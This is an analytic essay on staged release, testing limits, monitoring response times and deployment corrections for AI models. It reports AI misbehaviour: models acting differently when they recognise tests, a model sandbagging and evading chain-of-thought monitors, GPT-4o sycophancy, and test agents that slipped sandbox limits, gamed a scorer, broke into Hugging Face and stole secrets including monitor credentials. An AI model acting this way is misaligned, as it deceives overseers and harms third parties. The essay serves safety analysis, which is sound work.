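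The rule also assumes that the developer notices every case of harm. If it notices only one in ten, the bound after 10,000 uses with no harm noticed rises tenfold, to 3 in 1,000. The uses must be independent as well. Suppose the 10,000 uses come from 100 people, and whether harm occurs depends on the person rather than the request, as it might with advice to someone in a mental health crisis. The sample is then effectively 100 people, and the bound is 3 in 100 people.

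Laboratory tests that end with no failures need the same treatment. In one test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the target they were permitted to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. If such a test had 100 independent trials, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be 3%. That would be a large improvement on 48%, but still high for a model that people delegate work to every day.

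### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a system relying on complex software meets the requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

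Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, failures arrive at a constant average rate, and the observer starts with no knowledge of that rate. Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that the program will run for another $t$ hours without failing:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This probability is one half when $t$ equals $t_0$, so a thousand hours without a failure justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failures. The same confidence for a billion hours requires a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but a program running on thousands of aircraft has already been deployed.

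Applied to uses instead of hours, the formula implies that after 10,000 uses without failure, the chance of another billion without failure is 1 in 100,000. This estimate is too low if the developer has good independent reasons to think the model safe, but then those reasons provide most of the confidence and the stage adds little. Littlewood and Strigini found the same in an example where engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but want an even chance of a million hours without failure. The engineers essentially have to believe before testing that the system can run that long without failing.

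A good track record is one possible source of such belief. If a development method has succeeded all $n$ times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Five good releases in a row would give 6/7, or 86%. Even this estimate assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. The assumption is especially doubtful for a new AI model, which people want because it can do things the last one couldn't.

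Faults also get harder to find and fix as testing continues. In tests of a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. Common faults show up first, and the remaining ones can be very rare. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the repair is weaker evidence that the repaired system is reliable. Developers who retrain a model after each stage of a release face the same problem.

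Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They concluded that their basic message still held, but objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. The level of dependability engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. Cheap computing lets them simulate far more tests, but the doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks its results are right.

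### Why many clean uses can still mislead

AI developers can also generate very large samples. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A large sample tightens the statistical bound, but only for situations like those in the sample.

Early users are rarely representative of later ones. Developers pick them because they are trustworthy or skilled, so few are criminals or people who might rely on the model in a crisis. A million uses without incident by trusted partners would be decent evidence of how often the model makes mistakes in their work, but would show almost nothing about what criminals would do with it.

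Some harms also appear only with many users or after a long time. A chatbot that gives 10,000 people slightly slanted political advice will not change a national election, but the same chatbot with a hundred million users might. Emotional dependence can take months to develop. A method for getting past the safeguards spreads only after enough people have looked for one.

A further problem, specific to AI, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. The most important tests, those of dangerous behaviour, often require strange scenarios, so they may be the easiest to recognise.

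A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure this unspoken awareness from activity inside the model, and then to suppress it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the card, reports that with the awareness suppressed, the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better at refusing than it would be in real use. It is hard to say how much better, because suppressing the awareness changes the model and may have side effects. Across six versions of the experiment, more awareness also generally went with more misbehaviour, so the relation isn't simple.

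OpenAI's Astra, like other recent models, reasons in writing before it answers, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's card for Astra reports that the model controls what it writes there better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected. It also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The researchers mostly told it to do these things, so the results show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added to the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

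Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 9,000 out of 10,000 tests. Only the other 1,000 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, so if it passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. The developer doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, or which ones.

Staged release helps show how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, because real people with real tasks are harder to mistake for a test. It may not fully show how the model will behave in wide release, because the model could in principle tell the two stages apart, for example by the kind of customer it is working for.

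One unexpected result can outweigh many tests that found no problem. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Two updates that went wrong

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, the reply celebrated hunger. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

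OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the experts' unease and decided to launch the update.

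The A/B test was in effect a small release stage, but its criterion for judging the update was flawed. OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. The test's measures included similar ratings. Since people tend to like agreeable answers, a model that was too agreeable could score better. Testing the update on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

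The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the full rollback was complete after about five. OpenAI could make these corrections because the model ran on its own servers, but it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some updates first.

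On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a small update that was meant to collect data on new attack techniques but crashed them instead. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported.

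Withdrawing the update protected computers that came online later, but it didn't restore those that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the number of connected Windows machines was back to about 99% of normal on 29 July, ten days after the crash.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The July update was a different type, designed for responding quickly to new threats, and it went to all eligible machines at once. A bug kept an automatic checker from rejecting it. CrowdStrike also relied on a stress test from March and on the success of all four earlier updates of the same kind. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, four successes and no other knowledge give a 5/6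 chance that the next update succeeds. CrowdStrike knew more than that, but the four successes added little evidence that the July update was safe.

Even a tiny first stage would almost certainly have caught this fault. If the update crashed only half of the machines that received it, the chance of ten test machines all surviving would be about 1 in 1,000. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have been exposed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since said it will send such updates to a small group first, then to more customers. Customers will wait longer for protection against new attacks, but a fault this obvious would show within minutes.

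### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is worth delaying a decision that can't be reversed. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

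Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later restated the argument with two periods. A landowner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. The future benefits depend on something unknown, $\theta$, which the landowner will learn before the second period. Write $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the benefits in the two periods, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. The expected values of developing now and of waiting are

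$$V(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

$$V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

After developing, the landowner has no choice left. After waiting, the landowner learns $\theta$ and picks whichever option has turned out better. Someone who ignores the chance to learn would instead settle the second-period choice today, using averages, and would value waiting at

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

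The difference $V(0)-V^*(0)$ is the option value. It can't be negative, because choosing the better option in each case is on average at least as good as making one choice for all cases.

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and publication will bring benefits worth 10 next year, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and publication will cause a loss of 60. The average gain is 3. Publishing now also brings a benefit of 2 this year, for a total of 5. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting a year, waiting is worth only 3, so it should publish now. But if it will know by next year whether the model is dangerous, it can publish only if the model is harmless, which makes waiting worth 9 instead of 3, an option value of 6.

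A real stage may not reveal the danger. If it has a chance $s$ of revealing that a dangerous model is dangerous, waiting is worth $3+6s$, ignoring any benefit or harm during the stage itself. Waiting is then better than publishing now only if $s$ is above one third. A stage with a 0.01% chance of revealing a harm adds almost nothing, and the developer gives up a benefit of 2 to run it. The year's delay may still be worthwhile if the developer uses it for something more informative, such as better tests.

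Fisher also stresses that postponing an investment has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but that the effect also fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Learning with time or through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of technologies such as AI. It assumes that every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the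 least damage, go slowly, and speed up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch away from it. The damage each year is between one and five times the sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay loses comparatively little when the long-run benefits are very large.

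Adoption takes decades partly because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. With these numbers, the probability of disaster falls under Bayes' rule from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that the right numbers are hugely uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, stages release by type of use instead of number of users. The government lets sectors with little potential for harm use the technology freely and keeps it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

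In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology. They chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also accept that people might learn more from early use, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people learn about harms only through use. In his model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people or tasks that use it. He calls the alternative, learning without use, "lab learning". The table gives his results for first-period adoption, compared with a world in which nobody can learn. Optimists are people who would adopt the technology on present evidence,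 and pessimists would not.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may start using it |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

When adoption is reversible, even a pessimist may want to go ahead. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 40% chance that the technology is harmful and also causes damage of 3. Using it for one period has an expected loss of 0.2, but reveals whether it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, in which case people can enjoy a benefit of 1 in the next period. If they discount the future by 10%, the chance of that benefit is worth 0.54 today, which is more than the expected loss.

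If adoption is irreversible, the information helps only with uses that haven't started yet. Let $x$ be the share that adopts in the first period. In Gans's model, for someone who would adopt fully after a clean first period, the gain from learning is proportional to

$$x(1-x)$$

Here $x$ is the chance of discovering the harm if there is one, and $1-x$ is the share that can still avoid it. Without early use the harm isn't discovered, and with full use it is discovered too late for anyone to avoid it. This is a good formal argument for partial release, but it assumes that the chance of discovery rises in direct proportion to use. The arithmetic behind the rule of three implies that a small first stage is enough to reveal common harms, but very rare ones may go undetected until most of the use has already happened.

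Gans thinks learning in the lab works well for products that behave in use much as they do in tests, such as medicines or building materials, but less well where AI changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in the short term and still alter behaviour widely after release. The GPT-4o case supports Gans only partly. Wide use exposed the problem within days, but some expert testers had sensed it beforehand, and a test for sycophancy might well have caught it.

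Gans's argument is also weakest for the worst harms, because learning through use only helps if people can still act on what they have learned. He is mostly concerned with dangers such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which societies have faced before and can respond to.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked the safety practices of AI companies, considers staging less important than most other precautions. He argued that new models rarely go far beyond their predecessors, and that a developer wouldn't need staging if it did everything else well. That would mean drawing out a model's dangerous abilities before release, leaving a margin for any the tests missed, making the model hard to misuse, and monitoring its use. He doubted that any company did all of this well. He also expected staging to matter more once fairly small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible, but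 he did not think models had reached that point when he wrote. That part of the case against staging is weaker now that OpenAI classes Astra as its first broadly deployed model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability.

Stein-Perlman suggested that developers first release their most advanced models without letting customers train them further (fine-tuning) and without providing powerful software for running them on long tasks. Alternatively, a developer could give more access to only a few people and watch them closely. With few users, reviewers can read a large share of what the model does and look for near misses, which are more likely than the harm itself to occur in 10,000 uses.

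## Whether monitoring and correction act in time

Monitoring can reveal a danger or a near miss, but it prevents irreversible harm only if the developer acts before the harm occurs. The developer's response time must therefore be shorter than the time to harm, with both measured from the first detectable sign of danger. If a warning sits unread in a log for a week, the response time is a week longer.

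### Noticing, deciding and stopping

Response time includes the time it takes for a person or program to notice a warning sign, for someone to decide whether it calls for action, and for the action to take effect. Shortening one of these delays does little if another is much longer. An alert that arrives within a second is of little use if the person on duty lacks the authority or the means to switch the model off.

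A rough formula shows how much speed matters. Let $d$ be the share of dangers that the developer detects, $c$ the response time and $h$ the mean time to harm. Suppose that harm is equally likely to occur in any hour in which it hasn't occurred yet. The time to harm then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that a response after time $c$ still comes early enough is $e^{-c/h}$. If the correction always works, and fast dangers are as easy to detect as slow ones, then

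$$\text{share prevented} = d\,e^{-c/h}$$

The table gives some results for a developer that detects 90% of dangers.

| Mean time to harm | Response time | Share of harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 87% |
| 13 hours | 1 day | 14% |
| 13 hours | 30 minutes | 87% |

A one-day response works well against a project that takes a month and fails against an attack that takes half a day. Solving the formula for $c$ gives the slowest response that still prevents a chosen share $s$ of the harms:

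$$c = h\,\ln\frac{d}{s}$$

To prevent 80% of harms, a developer that detects 90% of them can take about three and a half days to respond if the mean time to harm is 30 days, but only about an hour and a half if it is 13 hours. Even an instant response would prevent at most 90%.

The exponential distribution is a convenient assumption, and real harms may follow a different pattern. If every attack took exactly 13 hours, a response after 12 hours would stop all the detected attacks and a response after 14 hours would stop none. The formula gives 36% and 31% for the same two responses. A developer that knows an attack's minimum duration can therefore aim to respond within that time.

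Averaging over different kinds of harm is riskier, so each kind needs its own estimate. Suppose half of the dangers take an average of 13 hours to cause harm and the other half take 30 days, for an overall mean of about 15 days. With a one-day response, the formula gives 84% for that mean, but the true share is 51% because the developer misses most of the fast harms.

### A sudden failure of the safeguards

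Clymer and colleagues used their risk model, which compares a safeguarded deployment with no deployment, to simulate many deployments in which novices start their attempts at different times. At some point a universal jailbreak appears and all the safeguards stop working. The yearly risk then rises quickly, but in their example it takes three months to exceed the developer's limit. They allow the developer one month to respond, which leaves two months to spare.

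The risk takes months to exceed the limit because attempts take a long time. Someone halfway through a project when the jailbreak appears gets better help only with the remaining work, and someone who starts that day may still need months to finish.

Both numbers are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, a stand-in for whatever a developer can conservatively promise, and the three months depend on the inputs they chose. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak changes neither the number of attempts nor their timing. That is doubtful, since news of a working jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and more attempts would push the risk over the limit sooner.

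The limit is also a level of expected harm, so harm can still occur while risk stays below it. Risk starts rising as soon as the jailbreak appears, and a person who was already close to success might succeed in the first week. A developer that responds within a month may keep risk below the limit, as it promised, and still be too late to stop that attempt.

To make a one-month response achievable, Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release. The testers would search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market, as attackers could. If the developer's forecast showed the risk crossing the limit within the next month, the developer would improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also recommend rehearsing the response before release.

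They concede that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and leave such fast harms to future research. In July 2026, AI agents showed that a serious cyberattack can happen that fast.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. That July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, so the incident provides little evidence about how well those safeguards work. It is useful here because OpenAI published the times at which its staff noticed, decided and acted, which companies rarely do.

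OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software, which they also used as a message board. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They counted 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce answers to their test by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

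The timeline below comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the software server |
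| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find the intrusion and take the server offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
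| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI's report describes what the team saw in May and the alert of 27 June, but its table of key events omits both. These are arguably the most important events for judging the response, because they came while there was still plenty of time to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) centres on them.

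Monitoring worked on 27 June, when the tool detected agents scanning the internal network a day after they had gained administrator rights. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets two weeks later, so a decision to stop the test could have taken a week and still prevented the break-in. OpenAI had more than six weeks to act, counting from the May observation.

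What was happening was harder for the staff to recognize at the time than it is in hindsight. They were running a test of hacking ability, so an alert about hacking was not surprising. The people who led the response in July also hadn't heard what one team had seen in May. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

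On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents reached the internet again by another route. Response time runs until a correction works, and this one did not work because it closed only one route and left in place the agents that had found it.

The attack moved much faster. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

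Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. OpenAI's alert came almost six days later, so its monitoring played no part in stopping the break-in.

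The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, where the agents were still active. Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account almost 13 hours after the alert. With a mean time to harm of 13 hours and 90% detection, a response time of five and a half hours would prevent 59% of harms. But the formula measures response time from the first detectable sign, and nobody noticed the Hugging Face break-in until more than eight days after the first secrets were stolen.

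Stopping the agents for good took longer still. OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using the research model's family. It stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version it had since found. A developer that doesn't know where all the copies of a model are running can't switch it off quickly, even if they are all on its own machines.

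Hugging Face could repair most of the damage by replacing credentials and rebuilding systems. Forlini points out that a similar attack on a bank or hospital might have had more serious consequences. If agents disabled a hospital's systems within 13 hours, patients could die before anyone at the developer had read the alert.

### What hindsight tests can show

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards it uses elsewhere would have helped. Its customer-facing classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output. When it repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that normally surround its models, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before execution would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each recorded run it checked.

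OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions. They covered many of OpenAI's other projects but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

This is good evidence that an automated monitor could have found the warning signs, and that much of the problem was missing monitoring coverage. OpenAI had a reason to turn off classifiers that block hacking, because they would have spoiled the measurement. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads what the agents are doing.

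OpenAI's test is weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented the attack, because it ran the reviewing model on records of what the agents did when nothing blocked them. If the reviewer had blocked their first attempts, the agents might have given up or tried something else. They rarely gave up, and they found a new route within a day of the tests resuming on the rebuilt server. The experiment with the usual instructions and software is more informative on this point, because the models could react to the changed conditions.

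OpenAI also knew what to look for. During its investigation, it improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, but it doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the monitoring that would have paged the team. A monitor tuned on one attack will tend to do well on that attack, but the next attack may look different. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the same monitor raises false alarms. That rate matters because a monitor that paged the security team every hour would also have paged it a day before the break-in.

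Reading the chain of thought worked well partly because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The later GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating. Such a monitor could therefore detect a smaller share of dangers in newer models than in those tested.

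METR and Redwood Research did not check these claims. Their review mostly covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and left out OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI reports that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped it validate key findings, but it doesn't list the hindsight tests among those findings.

The largest gap in the hindsight tests is that they don't show whether staff would have acted on an alert. Paging staff a day before the break-in would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and in June staff had an alert two weeks ahead and let the test continue. OpenAI has since given staff 30 minutes after a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Under this rule, the doubts of 27 June would have been a reason to stop.

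OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. With the 30 minutes for the decision, the response would take about an hour if stopping is immediate. That would prevent 83% of harms that take 13 hours on average, again assuming 90% are detected. These times are targets, and OpenAI was still developing the tools to halt every run of a given kind at once. It is also working on a system that stops a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

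### The tools of correction

Developers have many options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, September 2023) sorts them into five classes. The last column of the table adds a weakness of each class.

| Class | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban a person, or admit only approved people | A banned person may open another account |
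| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | A few answers may be enough to cause harm |
| Limits on abilities | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory, restrict how far it can act alone | Attackers look for ways around the limits |
| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off access to tools | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
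| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy it | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |

Having so many tools is meant to make it easier to act early. A developer that sees one suspicious pattern will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals use, but it can lower the limit on requests within the hour while it investigates. It can also keep a list of essential customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. Anthropic limits abilities in routine operation by switching from Fable 5 to an older model.

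O'Brien and colleagues describe a process with four stages, adapted from the way security teams handle computer break-ins.

1. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for action, and agrees who may decide.
2. During monitoring and analysis, it collects signs of danger and separates real incidents from false alarms.
3. In the execution stage, it contains the danger, fixes the cause and moves essential customers to a backup.
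4. During recovery and follow-up, it decides whether the model can return and changes its plans in light of what happened.

Preparation accounts for most of the time a developer can save when responding to an incident. In one hypothetical case, a model hacks other users' requests at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team on duty shuts the model down without waiting for them, because the developer's plan already allows this.

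O'Brien and colleagues also discuss giving more people the power to stop a model. Toyota let any worker on the assembly line halt production by pulling a cord. An AI company could likewise let any team that sees a model break out of its restrictions stop the run. Under such a rule, the OpenAI team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May could have stopped the run without first convincing the people responsible for security.

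Some corrections have to be automatic because a person would always be too late. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains how to design a new pathogen. Once the user has the text, nobody can take it back, so a filter has to block it before it leaves the system. They treat the theft of a model's weights the same way. With such harms, the irreversible act may come seconds after the first sign, so monitoring that alerts a human can at best prevent a repetition.

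Automation, like sensitive monitoring in general, produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million runs by AI agents are dangerous, and that a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, or roughly 11 false alerts for each real one. Staff who are used to dismissing false alerts may well dismiss a real one too. O'Brien and colleagues call this alert fatigue, a familiar problem in computer security.

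A more sensitive monitor can prevent less harm if its extra alerts slow the response. Suppose a developer raises its detection rate from 90% to 99%, but its response time grows from one hour to four. With a mean time to harm of 13 hours, the share of harms prevented falls from 83% to 73%. O'Brien and colleagues recommend matching the response to the certainty of the alert, with a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high threshold for shutdown.

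There is a good case for setting a fairly low threshold for a temporary pause when the potential harm is irreversible. The developer can undo a mistaken pause the next morning, with some work lost and some customers annoyed, but it can't undo the harm. The case is strongest for internal tests, where nobody outside the developer depends on the model. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reported that OpenAI paused one form of training for its new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. ChatGPT's users could carry on as before.

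Pausing a public model is harder, and O'Brien and colleagues expected it to become harder still as customers built more on these models. Their examples of quick withdrawals were new products that few customers' own products depended on. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours for its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. A company that withdraws a model also risks losing business to competitors who keep theirs running, so O'Brien and colleagues think regulators or industry standards may have to support the decision.

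### What a developer can withdraw

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw two much more important models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

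Both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, so the company could cut off everyone at once and later restore access. O'Brien (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the restrictions on both models had been lifted and that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison 2026).

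It is doubtful that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risk that other available models didn't pose. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders could not weigh its side.

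The case is encouraging, however, as evidence that developers can stop a deployment. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from a very large number of people within days of its release, and probably within hours of deciding to. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. In both cases, people first had to agree that there was a problem, which was much harder than the technical work.

The case also shows that a correction can be crude. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans as well. Defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost access to it for two weeks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree in advance on a list of essential users and a way to verify them.

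Withdrawing a model does not take back what people have already obtained from it. If Fable 5 had given someone a working attack on 10 June, that person would still have had it on 13 June. Anthropic keeps customers' data on Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. This may help it find out who received dangerous answers and warn possible victims, but this kind of correction is slower and less certain than switching off a server.

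How much of the damage from stolen information can be repaired depends on what was stolen. Hugging Face could make a stolen password useless by replacing it, and had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files. It had no such remedy for the private code the agents had copied. OpenAI could remove copies from places it knew about, but neither company could undo the disclosure to anyone who had already read them.

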